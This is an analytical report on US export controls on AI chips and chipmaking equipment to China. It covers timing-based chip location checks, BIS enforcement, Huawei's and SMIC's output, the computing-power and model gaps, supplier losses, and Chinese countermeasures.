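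The cheapest check of a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a trusted server in Singapore gets an answer in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometers, which rules out China. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel faster.

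The system depends on each chip having a secret key to sign its responses. Someone who copied the key could respond from a computer in Singapore while the chip was in Shanghai. A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet can't respond, so a missing response does not prove smuggling. But if 50,000 chips that a company supposedly rents out all stop responding, investigators would know to check that company first.

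CSET compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating chips remotely. According to Tavenner, its researchers judged that only physical inspections and these timing checks were secure and accurate enough. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any of them. They still recommend inspections to follow up on suspicious results, and they acknowledge that timing checks have serious limitations.

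O'Bagy objects that location tracking would raise costs and create privacy and security risks. Cost is the weakest of these objections. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has already deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, so some form of tracking is affordable. However, the fleet software Nvidia announced in December 2025 was optional, and a smuggler would decline it. The loss of privacy for a large data center is also small, because a timing check reveals only the chip's approximate location, not what it is calculating. Tracking would be more intrusive if the law covered chips in people's own computers.

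The security objection deserves more attention because any new function in a chip can contain flaws, and customers may suspect that a tool for locating chips could also disable them. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20 and cited American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting the requirement to location and letting outside experts examine the design. Some buyers would still be suspicious, but the check seems worthwhile because it could have settled the dispute over Megaspeed's chips in days.

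### The enforcement office

BIS would have to investigate whatever these checks found. It had a budget of $191 million in fiscal year 2024 and employed roughly 500 to 600 people, about half of them in enforcement. Congress raised the budget to $235 million for fiscal year 2026, which is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, compared her budget for export controls to "the cost of a few fighter jets".

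BIS has had only about a dozen officers abroad to check on buyers. Grunewald and Tim Fist noted in an earlier study of chip smuggling that one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia in 2023. One person could not regularly inspect data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, even with full cooperation from their governments. The new license requirements also give BIS more applications to review.

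More money for BIS has unusually broad support. Even O'Bagy, who opposes the Chip Security Act, wants Congress to give the agency more funding, technical experts and better tools. She sensibly argues that the government should enforce existing rules before adding new ones, but location checks would make a small staff more effective because inspectors would know which warehouses to visit.

Some delays have causes other than staff shortages, and hiring more inspectors would not have sped up the decision to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to impose those restrictions. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News.

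## How far have the controls slowed China?

Nobody can observe how China would have developed if its companies had been free to buy any chip or machine they wanted. Comparing China before and after the controls does not help much either, because BIS introduced them less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which sharply increased demand for AI chips worldwide. Beijing has also caused part of the shortage itself by rejecting many chips that Washington would have let China buy.

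In 2023, Nvidia said that China and a few other restricted countries had been providing 20% to 25% of its data center revenue. If China could buy a fifth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, it would get roughly 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about five times what Huawei will make. China's actual loss from the controls is probably smaller, because its AI companies have less to spend. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

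The graphics cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered in October 2026 cost more than $35 billion at list prices and provide at most 900,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. The same money would buy 875,000 of Nvidia's B300s at roughly $40,000 each, or about 2 million H100-equivalents. On this order alone, the controls deprived the buyers of more than half of the computing power they could have had.

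The controls' effect on China as a whole is usually judged by how many chips it makes, how much computing power it has and how good its AI models are. The controls act directly on chip production. Models also depend on talent, money and algorithms, so a change in the gap between Chinese and US models is much weaker evidence of the controls' effect.

### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. The Ascend chips are also much slower. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the high end of the uncertainty range.

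The estimate depends mainly on where Huawei can get memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. About a third depend on foreign memory, much of it from about 13 million stacks that Chinese companies bought in the last months of 2024, before the American ban took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because they rest on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's products.

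If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That figure is closer to a lower bound than a forecast, because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of this year's production. Chinese HBM production is also growing fast. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to increase its output from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times in 2026.

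Huawei's growth in 2024 and 2025 was a poor measure of Chinese manufacturing. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis found Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, so many of the chips it sold in those years used processor dies made in Taiwan and memory from Korea.

### SMIC's factories and yields

SMIC has more room to expand than the memory makers. SemiAnalysis estimated its capacity at 7 nanometers and below to be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, by SemiAnalysis's calculation. Huawei's phone business and other customers want the rest. One of those customers, Cambricon, was aiming for half a million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

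SMIC does not publish its yields, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company's 7-nanometer lines produce substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's. It also reports that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished package, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC.

The design of Huawei's chips also suggests that yields are a problem. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, many of them from TSMC. For the 950, which relies on SMIC, Huawei shrank them to about 400. A simple formula estimates the gain in yield:

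share of dies that work = (share of small dies that work)^(large area ÷ small area)

If 70% of SMIC's 137-square-millimeter phone dies work, the formula gives a yield of 18% for a 665-square-millimeter die and 35% for a 400-square-millimeter one. The smaller design roughly doubles the yield, but it is slower. Huawei's newest chip, the 950, does arithmetic more slowly than its predecessor, the 910C, because it has to be easier to make. The 950 is about half as fast as an H100, while Epoch AI's totals imply about 0.8 of an H100 for the 910C.

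### Chinese lithography machines

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at roughly 5 nanometers until at least the end of the decade, because China probably won't have advanced lithography machines of its own before 2030.

China has made some progress in building its own lithography machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. That December, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built an EUV prototype. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even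 then, the machine would need much more development before it could run continuously in a factory.

Huawei is also trying to do without better lithography. It plans to stack two or more layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding, and has started with phone chips. Most of the machines for bonding two layers are not under American export controls, a gap that the MATCH Act's clause on hybrid bonding would close. Besi, a Dutch company that makes such machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. But AI chips are much harder to stack because they are large and hot, and the first stacked Ascend is not due until 2030. Nvidia plans to stack circuits two years earlier, using a denser process.

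### Total computing power

Estimates of China's computing power are based on trade records, known data centers or chip sales. All of these sources have large gaps, but the estimates support the same general conclusion.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counted individual machines from public reports, put the United States at about 75% of total performance in March 2025 and China at 15%, but its data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers. Chinese operators have become more secretive, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of verified Chinese systems as lower bounds.

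Counting chips gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China. That is about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of around 2 million at the end of 2025. If the estimate of 1.3 million chips that weren't smuggled is right, the 90% range for smuggling puts China's total between 1.6 million and 2.9 million, or 8% to 15% of the world's roughly 20 million. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI.

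None of these figures includes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate what those companies can use.

The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* gives a figure of 96% for American firms, which overstates the lead because it counts chips by the company that designed them. An Nvidia chip in Beijing therefore counts as American.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center.

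China is further behind in adding new chips than in its existing stock. It had perhaps a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but Huawei will add less than 4% of what Nvidia adds in 2026. China's share will shrink unless it imports chips in large numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, which is why the H200 decision mattered much more than anything happening at SMIC.

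### The gap between models

The gap is much smaller when researchers compare models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. To express a gap in months, researchers take a Chinese model's score and look up when an American model first reached it. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 when it came out on December 1, 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so DeepSeek was at least seven months behind. (The margins of error overlap, so a single comparison like this could be off by months.)

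The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute publish similar comparisons, and The Decoder reports the British results. Bloomberg Intelligence expresses the gap as a percentage, reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

| Comparison | Period | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
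| Best open-weight and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 8 points | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight and leading models | 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 | The Decoder |
| Chinese and American performance | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May | *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* |

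The comparisons of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a proxy for China's progress, though many of the best ones are Chinese. Gaps measured in months are more informative than gaps measured in percentages. Suppose the best American model scores 90 out of 100 on a test and the best Chinese one scores 81, a gap of 10%. Later they score 98 and 95, a gap of 3%. The gap has shrunk partly because the American model's score can barely rise any further, even if the Chinese company is as many months behind as before. The same caution applies to the state newspaper China Daily's figure of around 3% in October 2026.

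The strongest evidence that China has caught up is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models of the time in tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see. But on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

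It also did much worse than the best American models at exploiting software flaws. CAISI based that result on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, American officials worry about this ability most, and the result does not fit a headline about China erasing the American lead. On this evidence, China has come closest to matching American models in the skills that are easiest to test and show off.

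### Why the model gap is small

A leading model needs only a small part of a country's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, split about evenly between research and serving users. The rest of America's computing power went to other AI companies, cloud customers, advertising systems and other uses. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) made this point when it predicted that China would match American models that year while staying far behind in total computing power. China did not match them in 2025, but the reasoning was sound.

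Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, hire from a large pool of talent, and read published research instead of repeating everyone else's experiments. A Stanford analysis cited by TIME found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's breakthrough had never left China to study or work.

Another shortcut is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. American officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes further allegations that the company used export-controlled Nvidia chips for Kimi K3. If the allegations are true, part of China's progress depends on the computing power of American companies, which paid for the expensive experiments first. In that case, distillation can keep China close behind but can't easily put it ahead.

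A shortage of computing power limits how many people a company can serve, how many experiments it can run and how many rival laboratories a country can support more than it limits the quality of the best models. Releasing a model's weights makes it easier to serve people, since foreign users can then run the model on their own chips. The controls could therefore have left China with far less computing power without keeping its best models far behind, so a small gap between models does not show that the controls failed.

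### What Chinese developers say

In January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave China at most a 20% chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years. Khawam reports that another Chinese scientist said that month that the gap with the United States "might even be widening". The release of Kimi K3 six months later suggests that this second remark was too pessimistic about models. Lin's forecast is harder to judge, because a company can release excellent models for years without becoming the leader.

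In 2025, a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American limits on computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells chips, so it had a commercial interest in making that claim. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips that year, but it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia chips, Epoch AI reports.

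Meituan, a food-delivery company, has since claimed to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the claim is technically plausible. If it is true, Chinese chips can now handle large training runs, though perhaps slowly and at high cost. Developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

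The most specific evidence that restrictions cause delay comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 26, 2026). It cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. With a year between releases, a model that came out seven months behind the American frontier would be 19 months behind just before the next release, compared with 13 months on the six-month schedule.

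That forecast is for the worst case and was made a week after BIS restricted foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. Moonshot could still legally rent smaller clusters. The same report says that Z.AI, a rival, has already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed this partly on American companies' better defenses against distillation, which are not export controls. The source also thought the new chip rule could delay the release until 2027.

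### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Chatham House argues that Chinese companies adapt to hardware limits instead of giving in to them, and cites Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro phone as an example. Some critics go further and say that the controls created the industry they were meant to hold back.

China was trying to build its own chip industry years before the first broad controls in October 2022. The government published a national plan for chips in June 2014 and set up a state investment fund, the Big Fund, a few months later. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed to make 70% of core components and materials at home by 2025. CXMT was founded in 2016, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. SMIC was shipping a simple 7-nanometer chip by July 2021, according to TechInsights.

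Some of this happened under American pressure. Washington had cut off ZTE in 2018, restricted Huawei from 2019 and put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. But the plans of 2014 and 2015 came before any of these measures.

A better version of the argument is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers. Before 2022, Beijing had money and targets but was badly missing the targets. Factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, supplied only about 17% of the country's chips in 2021, according to the research firm IC Insights. Most Chinese companies bought better chips from abroad while they could. Once they couldn't, they had to help Huawei fix its software and pay for its next designs.

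The controls very probably sped up Chinese chip design and software, and investment since 2022 fits this. The Big Fund's third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, about as much as its first two rounds together. Cambricon's market value reached 1.01 trillion yuan, although it has shipped few chips. Huawei's shipments have roughly tripled since 2024. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, says that China now works on every layer of AI, from chips to applications. The controls don't explain all of the investment, because the worldwide AI boom would have drawn money into Chinese chips anyway.

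The controls did not speed up manufacturing in the same way, because those on equipment and memory hold it back. A country can also become more self-sufficient while having fewer chips. Suppose that without the controls China would have imported 4.6 million H100-equivalents this year and made 300,000, but with them it imports 1 million and makes 900,000. Its own chips go from 6% of its supply to 47%, while its total supply falls by more than 60%.

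The controls would weaken US influence over China later. In an optimistic scenario for China's memory makers, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. That is still less than a fifth of what Nvidia might make in 2028, but it would meet much of China's demand and supply some foreign customers. Threatening to withhold chips would then achieve much less. Supporters of the controls are giving up influence in the 2030s for a lead now, which is worthwhile only if the next few years matter as much as they believe.

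### The Chinese military

The main reason for the controls is military, but the evidence is thinnest on their military effects. Most public evidence concerns what the army wants or buys. In 2022, CSET researchers found 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, nearly all designed by American companies. Kondi's more recent finds at universities with defense ties were also small. In October 2025, Reuters reported on about a dozen military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek's models. These records show that the army wants AI and American chips, but not that the controls delayed any weapon or made it work worse.

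Small numbers in public records are weak evidence of how many chips the army buys, since the most sensitive purchases would not appear there. But the army may not need many. If it wanted 50,000 H100-equivalents, it would need about 2.5% of China's estimated total at the end of 2025. Beijing could take them from civilian data centers even if the controls had cut the national supply in half, so civilian users such as Alibaba's customers would run short long before the army did.

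The controls could still weaken the army indirectly, by making China's best models worse than they would have been. But those models are only months behind, and armed forces often take years to put new software into service. A seven-month lag probably matters most in cyberattacks, where a new model can be useful within days and where Kimi K3 was furthest behind.

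## What have the measures cost US and allied suppliers?

US and allied suppliers publish accounts, so their losses are easier to measure than China's. The accounts show some large write-downs, and the Chinese market now matters much less to Nvidia. But Nvidia, AMD, ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA all had record sales in their 2025 financial years, largely because demand for AI hardware grew so quickly outside China.

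### Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January. The annual figures below come from *Segment Information* (2026), part of the company's annual report, and the half-year figures come from its report on the quarter to July 26 (Nvidia, 2026).

| Period | Revenue from Chinese customers | Total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
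| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

Nvidia's Chinese revenue doubled in the year to January 2025, when it could still sell the H20 without a license. Nvidia's figures are only a rough guide to what reaches China, because it assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters. It counts a chip that Alibaba buys directly for a data center in Malaysia as Chinese revenue, but one bought through a Taiwanese server maker as Taiwanese. Chinese revenue for the quarter to July 2025 was $4.0 billion by this method, but Fortune (2025) reported $2.8 billion based on billing addresses.

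The H20 ban of April 2025 did the most visible damage. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter before the ban, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and parts it had promised to buy (Nvidia, 2025). It expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next quarter (Alpha Spread, *Q1-2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). Nvidia's finance chief told investors that the government had allowed no grace period and that the H20 had no market outside China (Nvidia, *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). The second claim was slightly too pessimistic, since Nvidia soon sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

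Adding the $4.5 billion charge to the $10.5 billion of lost sales would count part of the loss twice. A shop that pays $40 for an item and can't sell it for $100 is $100 worse off than if it had made the sale, not $140.

Nvidia's total loss was at most roughly $26 billion in sales in the year to January 2026. This rough upper estimate assumes that China would have kept its 19% share of Nvidia's sales, or about $46 billion, while sales to other customers stayed the same. The true loss is smaller because Nvidia has often had too few chips to meet demand, so it could sell many of the chips China would have bought to other customers.

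The H200 licenses have recovered little of this. Nvidia began receiving them in February but had no revenue from them by late April (Nvidia, 2026). By July it had shipped a few chips, worth less than 1% of its data center revenue, and had written off $0.4 billion of H200 stock and orders. In the following quarter, licensed sales of $2.4 billion made up about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company has left such sales out of its latest forecast. Nvidia may still expect some, because in August it also assumed no such revenue for the quarter in which it then made the $2.4 billion of sales.

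Nvidia is also paying the 25% tariff itself. In its July filing, it said it had been unable to pass any of the duty on to Chinese customers and did not expect to. If an H200 sells for $30,000 at Nvidia's average gross margin of 75%, it costs $7,500 to make and the duty takes another $7,500. Nvidia's gross profit falls from $22,500 to $15,000, which is still half the sale price. Because Nvidia is absorbing the duty, the duty has not yet made its chips more expensive in China, and so has helped Huawei less than it would if buyers were paying it.

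These losses have not visibly hurt American research, although Nvidia and its supporters warned that they would. Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, 64% more than a year earlier. It spent another $19.7 billion buying back its own shares that quarter, so it had spare cash and was not cutting research for lack of Chinese customers. Huang also warned that the controls will help Chinese rivals grow until they shut American companies out, but that warning is about later years and cannot yet be tested this way.

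AMD had less AI chip revenue at risk. China supplied 24% of its revenue in 2024, but much of that came from ordinary processors for PCs and servers. AMD wrote off about $800 million after the US government restricted its MI308 chip in April 2025. Once it had licenses, it sold about $390 million of the chips in the last quarter of 2025 and reversed roughly $360 million of the write-down. Its revenue rose by about a third that year.

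### Equipment makers sold more, then less

The equipment controls had almost the opposite effect at first. The table gives China's share of each company's sales, from the companies' annual reports.

| Company | Financial year ends | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (new machines only) | December | 14% | 29% | 41% | 33% |
| Applied Materials | October | 28% | 27% | 37% | 30% |
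| Lam Research | June | 31% | 26% | 42% | 34% |
| KLA | June | 29% | 27% | 43% | 33% |

China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales also rose, from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to 44% in the next year and almost exactly half between April and June 2024.

Applied Materials warned that the October 2022 rule could cost it up to $2.5 billion in its 2023 financial year. Its sales in China that year were about $7.2 billion, almost the same as the year before, and in 2024 they reached $10.1 billion. The rule stopped sales to advanced factories, but Chinese companies were building many factories for older kinds of chips, which it mostly didn't restrict. They also bought machines early in case Washington tightened the rule.

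Stockpiling makes a control look harmless to suppliers at first and more harmful than it is later. A factory that would have bought 10 machines a year for three years might, fearing a ban, buy 20 in the first year and five in each of the next two. The supplier sells 30 machines either way, but its sales fall by 75% in the second year, even if no ban comes. Stockpiling probably explains part of the decline since 2024.

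China's share of a supplier's sales can also fall without China buying less. Lam Research sold about $6.3 billion of equipment to China in its 2024 financial year and about as much in 2025, while its total sales grew by almost a quarter. China's share dropped by eight percentage points because chipmakers elsewhere spent more, much of it on AI.

Later rules did have a cost. Applied Materials estimated that the December 2024 package would reduce its 2025 sales by about $400 million, or around 1.4%. It also expected to lose $600 million in 2026 from the rule on subsidiaries of listed companies, until BIS suspended that rule. ASML forecast in January 2026 that China would provide about a fifth of its sales that year. It had made a similar forecast for 2025, but the actual share was a third.

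### Korean and Taiwanese factories in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. Analysts generally think Xi'an produces more than a third of Samsung's flash memory and Wuxi about 40% of SK hynix's DRAM, so neither company can easily do without its Chinese plants. TSMC has much less at stake. Its Nanjing factory makes 16-nanometer chips and accounts for only a few percent of the company's capacity.

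The October 2022 rule covered factories like these because of what they make, regardless of who owns them. BIS first gave the Korean companies a one-year exemption. In October 2023 it made them "validated end users", which let suppliers ship approved equipment to named plants indefinitely without a license for each order. TSMC's Nanjing plant later got the same status.

On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it would end the Korean companies' authorizations on December 31. TSMC's also ended on December 31. BIS called the authorizations a loophole that gave a few foreign companies a privilege their American competitors lacked. It said it would grant licenses for what the plants needed to keep running, but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology. It estimated that the change would add about 1,000 license applications a year.

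Annual licenses replaced the old system. Around the turn of the year, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC obtained approvals for 2026 based on lists of what they expected to need. This is much better for them than applying for every spare part, but they now have to renew their US approval each year.

A license that covers only upkeep still gradually harms a memory plant. Flash memory makers cut costs by stacking more layers of storage cells on each wafer. If competitors go from 200 layers to 300, they can get up to 50% more memory from the same wafer, while a plant stuck at 200 has to accept the new market price. American officials have a reason to accept this harm, because Beijing could seize a foreign plant in a crisis or hire away its engineers. But the plants also take business from Chinese memory makers, which would gain if the plants declined.

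### Solidigm's New York plants

SK hynix agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's flash memory business, including the Dalian factory, and runs part of that business through Solidigm, a California subsidiary. *Solidigm weighs first US NAND fab, explores upstate New York* (Wang, 2026) reported in September that Solidigm was considering its first American factory. By late October, the company was discussing a $45 billion investment with the Commerce Department, according to *SK Hynix's Solidigm ties US$45B US NAND fab to Washington nod* (Chen, 2026).

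Solidigm would build a chip factory in Marcy, New York, only if the department licensed American equipment for the Dalian plant, whose revenue was to help pay for the project. The investment might eventually have reached $100 billion, according to *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. As of December 4, the department had not issued the licenses, and Solidigm had given up the site.

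The governor's office blamed the Trump administration. The missing licenses clearly mattered, because Solidigm had made the plan depend on them, but the flash memory market had also weakened. The research firm TrendForce, quoted in the Korea Times, found that prices fell across all product lines in November and expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. One person familiar with the decision said the slowdown contributed to it. Expected oversupply would be a good reason to delay two new factories even if Solidigm had every license.

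The timing of the license decision may have mattered as much as the decision itself. Anthony Picente, the executive of the county where the site lies, said that Solidigm still needed licenses and that a federal tax credit would expire at the end of the year, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). The credit covers 35% of qualifying investment in chip factories, but only if construction begins by December 31, 2026, so a license granted in January 2027 could have come too late for the project to qualify. If the whole $45 billion qualified, the credit would be worth almost $16 billion.

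It is less clear that SK hynix needed Dalian's revenue. It made an operating profit of about 47 trillion won ($33 billion) in 2025, and memory prices rose for much of 2026. The condition may have been partly a bargaining position, in which the company offered a factory in New York in exchange for a better one in China. The US government could reasonably refuse that exchange, but it makes little sense to leave the application undecided while threatening tariffs on companies that do not build in America.

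Lee reports that SK hynix broke ground in August on a $4 billion plant in Indiana for packaging high-bandwidth memory, with mass production planned for the second half of 2029. The plant will serve American AI companies directly and does not depend on a license for China. But it is less than a tenth the size of the New York plan and will not make flash memory.

### Beijing's countermeasures

China can also hurt suppliers with restrictions of its own. In May 2023, Chinese regulators barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker, citing security risks. Micron said the ban put a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue at risk. Micron was a convenient target because Chinese customers could buy from Samsung, SK hynix or Chinese companies instead.

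Two months later, Beijing announced that exporters would need licenses for gallium and germanium, metals used in radar, fast electronics, fiber optics and night-vision equipment. China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium. On December 3, 2024, one day after BIS published its large equipment package, Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban would reduce American economic output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. The estimated loss is small because industry uses little of either metal, but a company that can't make its product without gallium may have to stop production.

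Rare earths gave Beijing much more leverage. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licenses for seven of them and for magnets containing them. Shortages led Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week in May and Suzuki to stop making one of its cars in Japan. In October, shortly after BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, Beijing announced a far broader rule. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese approval to export certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. The rule was similar to the American de minimis rule but had a much lower threshold.

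Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce on October 30, 2025. Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries. Beijing suspended the October rule for a year and, soon after, the ban on gallium and germanium, but kept the April licensing system. Beijing had shown that it could make Washington suspend an export control, and the dispute had hurt carmakers and other manufacturers that had nothing to do with AI chips.

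The Nexperia dispute hurt bystanders even more directly. Nexperia is a Dutch company, owned by China's Wingtech, that makes simple chips costing a few cents each. Cars contain hundreds of them. Wingtech was already on the Entity List, so the American rule on subsidiaries would have restricted Nexperia as well. Court documents show that American officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. On September 30, the day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia under a 1952 law. The government said it feared the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting on American orders.

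Beijing responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico, and Volkswagen warned that it might run short. China allowed civilian shipments again in November, and the Dutch suspended their order soon afterward, but Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese units kept fighting over wafers and payments. In July 2026, the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the three American chip bills, saying that "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains serves nobody (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), though China's own export block had disrupted carmakers' supplies nine months earlier.

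Beijing has also limited what its own companies may buy. It discouraged purchases of the H20, restricted imports of the H200, told large internet companies in 2025 to stop ordering an Nvidia graphics card made for China, and required data centers with state funding to use Chinese chips. In its July filing, Nvidia blames the Chinese government for its unsold H200s.

Beijing's policy reduces Nvidia's revenue, but it hurts Chinese AI companies more, because they have to work with slower chips. Beijing accepts this because Huawei or Cambricon might win the orders Nvidia loses. Washington is therefore not responsible for all of Nvidia's losses in China, and Nvidia would probably not regain its old market share even if Congress repealed every chip control.

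### What allied governments want

The Netherlands accepts export controls in principle. When it announced its own in March 2023, the trade minister gave three aims: keeping Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, avoiding dependence on other countries, and preserving the Dutch lead in chipmaking. The third aim depends on ASML's commercial success. In 2024, then prime minister Dick Schoof said his government would consider ASML's economic interests before tightening the rules further. The current government opposes the MATCH Act for the same reason.

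Japan worries more about retaliation. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic measures if Tokyo further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and that Toyota had privately told Japanese officials it feared losing access to minerals. The fear was well founded, since in January 2026 Beijing banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users in a dispute over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. Japanese carmakers would bear much of the harm from a policy that mainly benefits American AI companies.

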